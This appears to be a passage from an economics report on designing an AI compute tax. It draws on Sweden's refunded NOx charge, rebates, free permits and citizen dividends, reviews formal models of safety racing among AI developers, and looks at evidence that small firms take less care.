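Since 1992, Sweden has charged firms for emitting nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and acidify lakes, and has returned almost all the revenue to the firms that pay. The charge began at 40 kronor per kilogram, about $5 at the time, and rose to 50 kronor in 2008. At first it applied to roughly 200 power stations, paper mills, waste incinerators and other combustion plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year. The government lowered the cut-off to 40 gigawatt-hours in 1996 and 25 in 1997, which brought the number of plants to about 400.

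Sweden's scheme excluded small plants because it required continuous emissions measurement, and the instruments were too expensive for them. But taxing only large plants would have encouraged companies to run small ones, which might be less efficient. To offset this advantage while keeping the charge high, Sweden returned the money to the charged plants as a group, in proportion to the energy each one produced.

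The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency calculates the refund each year. In 2024 the plants emitted 11,453 tonnes and so owed about 573 million kronor. After administration and reserves, the agency had 561 million kronor to return on 65,217 gigawatt-hours of energy, or 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour, according to its *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). The table applies that refund to three plants that each produce 100 gigawatt-hours.

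| Emissions (kg per megawatt-hour) | Charge (kronor) | Refund (kronor) | Net result (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 500,000 | 861,000 | +361,000 |
| 0.176 (the average) | 880,000 | 861,000 | −19,000 |
| 0.300 | 1,500,000 | 861,000 | −639,000 |

Cleaner plants therefore receive money from dirtier ones. In 2024, 113 production units were net recipients and 302 were net payers. Pulp and paper mills paid 43 million kronor more than they got back, while power and heating plants received a net 35 million.

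*Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) reports that NOx emissions per unit of energy fell from 407 kilograms per gigawatt-hour in 1992 to 205 in 2007. The agency puts the fall by 2024 at about 57 percent but says progress has stagnated since the 2010s.

Plants already had individual emission limits from 1988, so the charge may not have caused the whole fall. The best evidence that it had an effect comes from the plants that joined in 1996 and 1997. Sterner and Höglund report that these plants initially emitted about as much per unit as the original plants had in 1992, and that their emissions began to fall immediately. Among 73 plants subject to both the charge and the limits, average emissions in 2001 were 40 percent below the legal limits, though the limits gave plants no reason to go below them. Measurement also helped, because it showed operators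 how adjusting the burners changed their emissions, and about a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing as a result.

Total emissions have fallen much less. According to the agency, they have dropped 10 percent since 2000, when the cut-off was already at its present level, while energy production has risen 27 percent. The refund probably explains little of that growth. Sterner and Höglund estimated that the same charge without refunds would have raised the cost of energy by less than 10 percent and cut production by only 2 to 3 percent.

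The refund also reduced bunching below the cut-off. When the threshold fell from 50 to 40 gigawatt-hours, 15 plants that produced between 50 and 55 joined the scheme, and Sterner and Höglund suspect that some had previously stayed just under 50 to avoid it. But these plants accounted for only 1.7 percent of the energy covered. A plant with average emissions loses almost nothing by joining, so only the dirtier ones have much reason to stay small. Very clean producers have an incentive to join and collect refunds, so the agency excludes nuclear power stations.

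Refunds may also have made Sweden's high charge politically possible. France introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1990 and spent the revenue on subsidies for cleaner equipment and research. Because of worries about competitiveness, it set the rate at about 1 percent of the Swedish level and did not require continuous measurement. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner cite a comparison that found no measurable effect on French emissions.

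### Why a rebate per token would weaken an AI tax

An AI tax could copy Sweden by charging for compute and returning the revenue per token or per dollar of sales. If the tax is $1 per unit of compute and the incumbent and the entrant get the same number of tokens from each unit, each developer receives exactly what it paid, however much it grows. Under the earlier assumption that the two would use 1,430 units without a tax and 1,100 with a $1 tax, the rebate takes them back to 1,430. The tax still rewards a developer for using less compute per token, but it does not restrain scale.

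For nitrogen oxides, losing the reduction in output mattered little. Sterner and Höglund say this is the case if the charge is a small part of the product's cost, buyers are not very sensitive to price and there are many technical ways to cut emissions, but they warn that the loss may be very important for greenhouse gases. Frontier AI looks more like the greenhouse gas case, or worse. If a very large model is dangerous because of its scale, a tax that lets developers grow for free fails at its purpose.

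The Swedish scheme also measured the pollutant itself. A compute tax with a rebate per token rewards fewer calculations per token, which makes AI cheaper but not necessarily safer. A developer could earn refunds for years by buying better chips. The design would suit harms from use much better if a regulator could measure harm per token directly, for instance by counting how often a model helps with real attacks. A developer would then profit from being safer than its rivals, much as it would from a credit for certified safety work.

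Size is another difference. Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, find that refunds keep essentially the same incentive to cut emissions as a tax, but only as long as there are many producers. A firm that cuts its emissions also shrinks the pool of money that everyone shares, and a firm with a large share of the output bears a large part of that loss. If t is the tax and s is the firm's share of total output, it gains only

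t(1 − s)

for each unit of harm it removes. The largest owner in Sweden never had more than 12 percent of the output in the scheme's first 16 years, so it kept at least 88 percent of the saving. The incumbent in the running example has 91 percent of the output. If it eliminates a taxed unit without losing output, it saves $1 in tax and loses 91 cents of its refund, which leaves 9 cents. The entrant keeps 91 cents.

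Fischer (2003), in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, points out that a monopolist would have no incentive because it would get back everything it paid. Her alternative is a fixed rebate. If the government announces the amount per unit of output in advance, instead of dividing up whatever the tax raises, the incumbent can no longer affect the rebate and keeps the full $1 incentive. The published version, Fischer (2011), under the same title, compares the two schemes for two unequal firms. For the same emissions per unit, dividing up the revenue leads to more output, more emissions and higher costs than the fixed rebate. With a fixed rebate, however, the government takes the risk that the tax raises too little to pay for it.

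Market power can also be an argument for rebates. If large developers hold back output to keep prices high, a payment per unit sold encourages them to sell more. According to *Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes* (2000), refunding the tax by market share can be part of the best policy when firms have market power and pollution rises in proportion to output, but it does harm when firms have no influence over prices. As with the discount for dominant sellers, this argument applies to sales of AI services and gives little support for larger training runs.

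Entrants fare worst when they owe the tax before they have anything to sell. Suppose the entrant uses its 100 units to train its first model, while the incumbent already has customers. The government collects $100 from the entrant and $1,000 from the incumbent, then pays the whole $1,100 to the incumbent, which gains $100 at the entrant's expense. A rebate per dollar of revenue has the same flaw and also gives nothing to a developer that releases its models free. A rebate per token rewards a cheap model's output as much as an advanced one's, and a developer could inflate its count with text that nobody reads.

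Refunds by market share also discourage developers from sharing safety methods. Suppose a regulator could measure harm, and one developer discovered a way to halve it. If the incumbent taught the method to the entrant, the entrant's tax would fall by $50, and the incumbent's refund would fall by 91 percent of that, or $45. If the entrant taught the incumbent, the incumbent's tax would fall by $500, and the entrant's refund would fall by 9 percent of that, also $45. Under an ordinary tax, there would be no refund to lose. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner think this matters most for knowledge that a firm cannot patent, such as how best to adjust a burner. Much of what AI developers learn about making models safer may be of this kind, and at present they lose little by publishing it.

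### Free permits for computing

Instead of taxing compute, a government can require developers to hold tradable permits for the compute they use. If a permit for one unit sells for $1, using that unit costs a developer $1 even if it got the permit for free, because it could have sold the permit instead. Giving permits away therefore resembles taxing compute and returning the revenue, and the method of distribution matters for the same reasons in both cases.

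Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose free permits for the electricity that companies use to run AI models. They want to save energy and help academics and small companies compete. They leave out training because they think a cap on it would damage research, so the scheme does not address the risks of training a dangerous model.

Only companies that do more than a certain amount of computing would take part. Each would receive permits equal to its computing multiplied by a benchmark for electricity per calculation and by an "assistance factor", which the government could raise or lower for particular companies. A company that used less electricity per calculation than the benchmark would have permits left over to sell. Bornstein and Bedi expect efficient small companies to earn money this way and so survive their early losses.

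This rewards efficiency rather than small size. If the incumbent and the entrant both use 10 percent less electricity than the benchmark, and a permit for one unit costs $1, the incumbent makes $100 and the entrant $10, which is 10 cents a unit for each. Large companies may well be more efficient, since they can afford the newest chips. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold. A small company below the participation threshold would have no permits to sell, however efficient it was.

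A new company could be worse off under free permits based on output than under a tax with equal credits. Bornstein and Bedi give the European carbon market's two-year rolling average as an example of how to measure output. Under that measure, an entrant with no history would have to buy its first permits while established companies received theirs free.

They also offer a proof that companies would compute less under the scheme, but the proof treats the number of free permits as fixed. Under their formula, a company that computes more now earns more free permits later. If its efficiency matches the benchmark, it eventually recovers the whole cost of the extra permits it needed, just as an average plant recovers its charge in Sweden. The formula also sets no limit on the total number of permits, which grows with total computing. The scheme would therefore keep pushing companies to use less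 electricity per calculation but give them little reason to do fewer calculations.

Giving every company the same number of permits would transfer too much money from large developers to small ones. If the government divided 1,100 permits equally, the incumbent and the entrant would each get 550, and the incumbent would have to buy 450 from the entrant for $450. That is more than twenty times the entrant's compliance cost, and it would attract far more sham companies than a $20 credit. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allocation for a different reason. They argue that OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn some away if it received no more permits than a small company such as Harvey. But OpenAI could buy permits from Harvey, and in Bornstein and Bedi's own model a company's computing depends on the permit's price, not on how many it received free.

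A more modest way to help is to set the entrant's assistance factor at 1.2, which would give it 120 permits for 100 units of computing. It could sell the spare 20 for $20, which is exactly its compliance cost. Unlike an equal credit, though, the extra permits would grow with the entrant's computing and so would also subsidise its expansion.

### Paying the money to citizens

A government can instead divide the revenue equally among citizens. Economists have studied this for carbon pricing, including Burtraw and Parry (2010) in *Options for Returning the Value of CO2 Emissions Allowances to Households*. The best-known proposals for AI would share the industry's profits rather than revenue from a risk tax. Faivre and Cen mention Sam Altman's American Equity Fund, which would distribute gains from owning AI capital. OpenAI revived the proposal in a recent policy paper. A dividend from a risk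 tax would pay the people who bear the risk.

A dividend doesn't help any developer, so the entrant still pays 18 cents a unit more than the incumbent. But it avoids the problems of credits and rebates. The full tax still applies to each developer's next unit, nobody can collect more by selling more, and it is harder to invent people to claim extra dividends than to set up companies to claim extra credits or rebates.

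The revenue could be trivial or substantial, depending on the tax rate. A levy of 0.1 percent on the four largest companies' planned investment would raise $725 million, about $2 for each of some 340 million Americans. A tax of half the price of compute, as in the earlier examples, would raise roughly $280 billion, or $820 each, if spending fell by 23 percent in response. That estimate treats all the investment as taxable compute, so it only indicates the scale.

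Citizens also have a better reason than a research agency to accept a rate that raises less money. In the earlier example, the tax raises the most money, about $1,550, at a rate of $2.17. Citizens would receive larger cheques at that rate than at $4, but developers would use 715 units instead of 110. If each unit does $4 of harm, the 715 units would do $2,860 of harm, much of it to the same citizens. Leaving aside what they gain as customers, citizens are better off with the $4 tax. The weakness of this argument is that citizens can see a cheque more easily than a lower risk of disaster.

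The dividend's main political drawback is that developers get nothing back, which gives them a strong reason to fight the tax. The Swedish refund reduced this kind of opposition. A government could make a smaller concession by paying the two $20 credits first and sending the remaining $1,060 to citizens. Entrants would then pay the same per unit as incumbents, and the dividend would lose less than 4 percent of its funding.

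## What race models say about helping weaker developers

Exemptions, credits and public compute lower an entrant's costs compared with an incumbent's. If they work, more developers compete and the gaps between them shrink. Governments usually want that, but AI developers may respond to closer competition by spending less on safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Researchers have modeled this race formally since 2013. The models partly support the concern about safety spending, but they differ on which developers a government can safely help.

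### How a close rival reduces safety

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it would go without safety precautions, and chooses a level of precautions k between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus k, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the world avoids disaster equals the winner's k.

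The teams also care who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes this "enmity", e, as how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own precautions to just below k − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about k − Δ. If it holds back, it expects (1 − e)k. It will therefore hold back only if

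(1 − e)k ≥ k − Δ, which means k ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, it chooses a precaution level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a subsidy raises the runner-up's capability by 0.2, the lead halves and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. The same subsidy would change nothing if it went to a team that remained in third place, because the leader only has to stay ahead of its closest rival. So in this model, helping a developer near the frontier is dangerous, but a tax exemption for small developers far behind it is harmless.

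Adding teams makes a close race more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). The table gives the chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1. In its middle column, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each chooses a precaution level of μ/(ne).

| Teams | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | Chance of disaster if teams know all capabilities |
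|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

*Racing to the precipice* reports the surprising result that a team has less reason to take risks when it doesn't know where it stands than when it knows it is just behind. This might be a reason to keep tax returns confidential if they report training compute. But later work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where a team can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners.

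The danger is greatest when risk-taking matters more than skill. If capabilities varied three times as much (μ = 3), the leader of a two-team race would be far enough ahead to take full precautions 44 percent of the time. Larger differences between developers make the race safer, but an entry subsidy is meant to reduce those differences.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

Armstrong and colleagues take each team's capability as given, so their model has no price that a tax or subsidy could change. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add one. Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Its performance is

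p = B·X_p^β,

where B measures how productive the developer is and β how quickly performance grows with compute. Its safety is

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ),

where A and α play the same roles for safety. The last term is the safety-performance tradeoff, the degree to which making a system more capable makes a given level of safety harder to reach. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on it. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

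The number s is the odds of avoiding disaster, so odds of 4 mean an 80 percent chance of avoiding it. Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In the first, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so two developers with odds of 4 have a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, chance of avoiding one. In the second, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance stays at 80 percent. The first method suits harms such as model theft or a loss of control during testing. The second suits a race in which only the earliest very powerful system is dangerous.

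A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of all developers' total performance. The prize is worth 1. If a disaster happens, the prize is cancelled and each developer loses d.

To see how the tradeoff affects the result, multiply all of a developer's compute by c. The safety compute raises s by a factor of c^α. The performance compute raises p by c^β, which lowers s by c^(θβ). Together they multiply the odds by

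c^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute. If θ is 2, doubling all compute multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(−0.5), a 29 percent cut. If θ is 0.5, it multiplies them by 2^0.25, a 19 percent increase. An 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster would fall to 74 percent in the first case and rise to 83 percent in the second.

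Competition affects how developers divide their compute between performance and safety. If a developer's chance of winning is q, raising its performance by 1 percent adds about q(1 − q) percentage points to that chance. Under independent risks, the developer loses q + d in a disaster, its expected prize plus the direct cost. The ratio q(1 − q)/(q + d) roughly measures the developer's temptation to put performance before safety at a given level of risk.

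| Chance of winning | Gain from 1% more performance (percentage points) | Temptation if d = 0.1 | Temptation if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

If a subsidy turns a 90–10 race into an even one, the leader's temptation to be reckless rises sharply, however much it would lose in a disaster. The weaker developer's temptation falls slightly if it would lose little in a disaster and doubles if it would lose a lot. Helping a weaker developer can therefore make it more careful, but only if it was reckless because it had little to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this exception, since people who fell behind in its two-player game were more likely to choose the unsafe option, though a laboratory game is weak evidence about companies.

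### Cheaper compute for everyone or for one developer

Jensen and colleagues cannot solve their equations exactly, so they compute the outcome for many combinations of values and report four claims that held in all their tests.

The first concerns a uniform price. If the developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 when α and β are equal. A flat tax on compute improves safety in exactly the cases where a general compute subsidy harms it.

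Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues think a strong tradeoff is probably more likely than a weak one. They also cite evidence for a weak one, including a study by Bai and others in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. Customers can also push developers to improve safety along with capability, since few people would buy a capable but unsafe self-driving car.

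The second claim is that a government can make disaster as unlikely as it wants by making compute cheap enough for a single developer, as long as developers lose something in a disaster. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. When one of two equal developers gets a small discount, it buys more performance, which makes safety harder to achieve if θ is high, and the race remains close. The favoured developer has little left to gain from performance only when the discount is so large that its rival can hardly compete. It can then spend its cheap compute on safety.

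A weaker developer would probably need an even larger subsidy to become dominant, because it would first have to catch up with the leader, and the race would be closest at that point. Public compute on the scale of the NAIRR is far too small for this. A large enough programme would create a monopoly, which defeats the purpose of helping entrants. The claim that a dominant developer would spend less also assumes that developers want performance only to beat their rivals. If they value having advanced AI sooner for its own sake, even a dominant developer will keep spending on it.

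The third claim is about whether to help a stronger developer, meaning one with a higher B, or a weaker one. In the examples that Jensen and colleagues plot, the stronger developer is twice as productive, and a subsidy halves the price of compute. If risks are independent and θ is low, subsidising the weaker developer is safer, because both developers are willing to invest in safety and a larger gap would push the weaker one to cut corners. If θ is high enough, subsidising the stronger one is safer, because a clear lead reduces the pressure on it. At the highest values of θ they plot, subsidising neither is safest. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes some cases where more capable systems are easier to make safe.

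An exemption gives the weaker developer a discount. In the earlier example, an exempt entrant pays $2 for a unit of compute, while a taxed incumbent pays $3. If the tradeoff is strong, this increases risk because the entrant pays for less of the harm it causes and because the race gets closer. If the tradeoff is weak, an exemption could improve safety, but a tax on everyone's compute might not do so, and the government would have less reason to want a compute tax.

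The fourth claim is about favouring a careful developer when two developers disagree about A, so that the careful one thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, subsidising the careful developer is safer than subsidising its rival. If the disagreement is modest, subsidising the careful developer can make a disaster more likely than subsidising its rival would. If risks are independent, helping the careful developer is not guaranteed to be better, even when the disagreement is large.

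Carefulness can also mean expecting a disaster to do more damage. In one example where the careful developer's d is twice its rival's, subsidising the rival is safer at every plotted value of θ. A subsidy to the careful developer makes its rival cut corners to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for that. A subsidy to the rival gives it a lead, which reduces its temptation to take risks, and the careful developer gives up less safety in response than the rival would. If A is ten times higher and B is halved, subsidising the careful developer becomes safer at high θ. An agency that gave public compute to the slightly more safety-minded of two close competitors could therefore increase the danger even if it had judged them correctly.

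Jensen and colleagues test a finite number of combinations of values, so they call their claims robust observations, not mathematical proofs. Most of their tests involve two developers, who choose once and know everything about each other, including each other's beliefs. The model treats compute as the only input, although talented staff and data also matter. They judge each policy only by the chance of disaster, so they don't count what customers gain from a cheaper or better product.

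This model's most important limitation for judging tax relief is that developers can neither enter nor leave the market. A fixed allocation of free compute, an equal credit or an allowance does not change the price of the next unit for any developer that buys more than the relief covers, so in the model that developer makes the same choices as before. These designs look perfectly safe only because the model leaves out their main purpose, which is to let new developers enter the market.

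### When relief adds another developer

Several 2026 models vary the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much compute to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Slowing down gives safety research more time but makes a lab less likely to win a commercial prize.

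A lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard (roughly, the total risk built up over the period) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With three labs, r of 0.25 percent, κ of 7.5 percent and π of one half, the total is 8.3 percent. Labs that chose their pace together would accept a delay that saved just 0.25 percent.

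| Labs | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The levels are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three labs spend half their compute on research. The direction of the effect is more informative, though it depends on how a new lab changes the total hazard. The table assumes that, at a given pace, the number of labs doesn't change how dangerous the industry is. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the pressure to race peaks at three labs and then eases, but the total risk still rises with every lab up to five, the largest number Gan tests.

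Each new lab in Gan's model has as much compute and as good technology as the others, so the results are a reason not to help create a fourth frontier company. They have little bearing on a university team or a start-up with a few thousand GPU-hours. Restraint also has to cover every frontier lab to work well. If one of three labs slows to the pace they would choose together, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75 to 57 percent, but it falls to 6 percent if all three slow down. A small-developer exemption would therefore be a serious mistake if it covered a frontier lab, which could happen if the threshold were based on revenue.

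Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. Public compute used for published research therefore adds less to the race than public compute given to a company that keeps its methods secret. But university publications would not oblige the leading labs to share anything. Gan also leaves out the foreign rivals who would read the same papers.

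*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms by a different route. In its model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed. The abstract for an earlier version of the model, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), describes two opposite effects of extra rivals on each firm. Each firm has less influence on who wins, which weakens its reason to race. But a firm suffers from its own haste only if it wins, and since winning becomes less likely, it also has less reason to be careful. On balance, total speed and the risk of catastrophe both rise.

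Giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. Firms expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence if there are fewer than a critical number of them. With more firms, they expect to lose but race anyway, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because firms can spend them on safety as well as speed. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources, and suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

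This is almost the opposite of a small-developer exemption, which encourages more firms and gives the least support to those already at the frontier. The model is more favorable to a public project, because a government lab that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome, partly by making private competitors more cautious. The model cannot show whether a real public lab would stay cautious once it was close to winning, which is a political question.

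### The dangers of fewer developers

If these models were the whole story, a government might prefer to have one developer and leave it alone. But a monopolist has its own reasons to take too much risk. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a single firm decides whether to release a system now or test it first. Its incentives match society's only if

uncompensated harm ÷ the firm's liability = customers' gain ÷ the firm's profit.

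Suppose a monopolist's unsafe release would do $100 billion of harm, of which the firm would have to pay $10 billion. The first ratio is then 9. If customers gain only as much as the firm earns, the second ratio is 1, and the monopolist will release too readily. Gan's benchmark has the same problem, because labs that choose their pace together still ignore losses outside the industry. Having fewer developers may slow a race, but it doesn't make any of them pay for external harm, so there is still a case for a corrective tax.

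Choi and colleagues also find that competition can cause either too much early release or too little. In their model, two firms learn whether a system is safe partly by watching what happens when one is deployed, and they can withdraw it if it turns out badly. If testing is imprecise, each firm may wait for the other to release first, even though both would be better off if both released early. When the odds that the technology is unsafe are low, the firms race to release, and at somewhat higher odds they wait for each other. At very high odds neither releases early, which is also what they would choose together. The argument assumes that a release can be reversed, so it applies much better to chatbot errors than to a loss of control.

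A race to release is more likely when two firms' systems are similar, because each firm can then be more confident that both are safe and that releasing first will be worthwhile. Public compute could make systems more similar if every start-up used it to refine the same open model. Sharing a model would also expose more users to a single flaw, as would dependence on one dominant company's model.

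Competition may improve safety when the risk is everyday errors such as toxic replies or bad advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Accidents raise a business's costs, so a business that invests in safety can take sales from its rivals, and the businesses together spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of a safer model. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. For everyday errors, the results support helping small companies that adapt existing models, which are also the least likely to alter a race at the frontier.

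### Rewarding conduct instead of size

These models all concern relief based on a developer's size or position. A government could instead treat developers according to how they behave. Han, Pereira and colleagues model something close to this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020). In their model, developers either follow safety precautions, which cost money and time, or ignore them and work faster. Successful strategies spread as developers copy one another.

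Suppose ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the prize for finishing first is large. If unsafe work has more than a 78 percent chance of ending in disaster, developers take precautions without any incentives. Below 33 percent, developers do better by ignoring precautions, both individually and as a group. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if all took precautions, but unsafe development spreads. For a speed advantage v, the upper boundary is 1 − 1/(3v) and the lower is 1 − 1/v.

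Jensen and colleagues describe the incentives in this model as government taxes and subsidies, but safe developers provide them, slowing their own work to do so. They might report a reckless rival to the authorities, or share knowledge and staff with a careful one. A strong enough penalty makes safety prevail throughout the middle range, but below 33 percent it also suppresses work that would have been worth the risk. Rewards for safe developers avoid this over-regulation and can speed up their work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge and punishing only those who break one.

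In the 2020 model, only the reckless developer loses anything in a disaster, so the model's 33 percent boundary would be far too high for harm that falls on the public. Suppose a disaster wiped out the developer's gains and also did nine times as much damage to other people. Work with even a modest chance of disaster could then do society more harm than good on average, and a penalty that looked like over-regulation in the model could be justified.

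## Evidence on whether small and new firms take less care

Relief from an AI tax goes to small or new developers, and the objection is that they may be careless. A small developer uses little compute or has few assets, a new one has no track record, and a careless one does more harm per unit of compute than it would if it took reasonable precautions. A ten-year-old company can be small, and a new one can have billions of dollars from investors. Tax authorities can check size and age fairly easily but can hardly measure care, so it matters how well size and age predict care.

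### Why firms with few assets may take less care

The main theoretical reason to expect small firms to take less care is that they can't pay for all the harm they might do. Economists call such firms judgment-proof. Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one.

Suppose a developer's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and $20 million of testing would cut the chance to 2 percent. The testing is worth doing because it prevents $30 million of expected harm. A developer with $10 billion would have to pay for the whole accident, so it tests. A developer with $100 million can lose no more than that, so testing reduces its expected loss by only $3 million, and it doesn't test. It would need at least $667 million in assets for the testing to be worthwhile.

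The asset threshold is lower under a negligence rule, which makes developers pay only when they failed to take proper care. Testing then removes the developer's whole liability instead of reducing the chance of it, so a developer with $400 million would test. Shavell proves that, in general, firms start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under a negligence rule than when they must pay for every accident.

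The amount a developer has at stake matters more for some accidents than for others. The table shows the most each developer would spend to cut the chance of an accident by three percentage points if it had to pay for every accident it caused.

| Size of the accident | Worth spending, counting all harm | Developer with $100 million | Developer with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
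| $1 billion | $30 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| $20 trillion | $600 billion | $3 million | $3 billion |

Size makes no difference to how much a developer spends on precautions against small accidents. For a billion-dollar accident, only the smaller developer spends too little. For a catastrophe, the larger developer would spend a thousand times as much as the smaller one, but still only half a percent of what the precaution is worth. Every developer is judgment-proof against the worst risks of AI, meaning that it could not pay for all the harm.

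Shavell distinguishes two mistakes that a judgment-proof firm makes, taking too little care and doing too much of the risky activity. A tax charged in advance corrects the excess activity, because the developer pays for expected harm before any accident. If the tax is on compute, it does nothing about the lack of care, because the amount owed doesn't depend on how careful the developer is. Exempting small developers therefore removes the tax from the firms that liability deters least. Kaplow similarly points out that governments often justify regulation on the grounds that some firms could not pay for the harm they do, and then exempt many of those firms. He adds that small firms have less of a reputation to lose.

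Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. In the example, an insurer that could check whether the developer had tested would charge $20 million if it had and $50 million if it hadn't, which is reason enough to test. If the insurer can't check, insurance weakens the incentive further, because the developer no longer risks even its own $100 million. Shavell notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that such requirements may also shut out some low-asset firms that ought to operate.

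### Small firms in hazardous industries

Changes to liability rules in the early 1970s gave American firms more reason to fear lawsuits over dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) study hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The delay gives a firm time to arrange its affairs so that it has little left to pay with, for example by handing the dangerous part of production to a separate small company. Ringleb and Wiggins link the change in the rules to a substantial change in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, which Kaplow describes as a large increase in their number.

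This evidence shows who did the dangerous work, but not how carefully they did it. Small firms might also have entered because liability raised established firms' costs and left room for competitors. But if Ringleb and Wiggins are right about the cause, some of the small firms existed because larger ones wanted to get rid of a risk.

The best evidence on care comes from Texas oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its operator should plug it to protect groundwater, but a firm that goes bankrupt can leave the well to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to carry a bond or similar insurance against such costs. From March 2002, each firm had to have the bond when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state regulator had already assigned. Because firms could not choose when the rule reached them, Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could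 measure the law's effect by comparing firms that had the bond with similar firms that did not have it yet.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports how many firms left the industry each year, by firm size. The years run from March to February, and the sample includes only firms already producing before 1997.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
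|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule drove out small firms and hardly affected the largest. Smaller firms had also taken much less care. In the three years before the rule covered all departing firms, departing firms in the smallest four-fifths abandoned 0.089 unplugged wells per lease they had operated, about five times the 0.017 for the largest fifth. Afterwards the smaller firms' figure fell to 0.029, while the largest firms' hardly changed. Before the rule took effect, the smaller firms also broke water-protection rules about three times as often per lease as the industry as a whole, and their rate then fell by a third.

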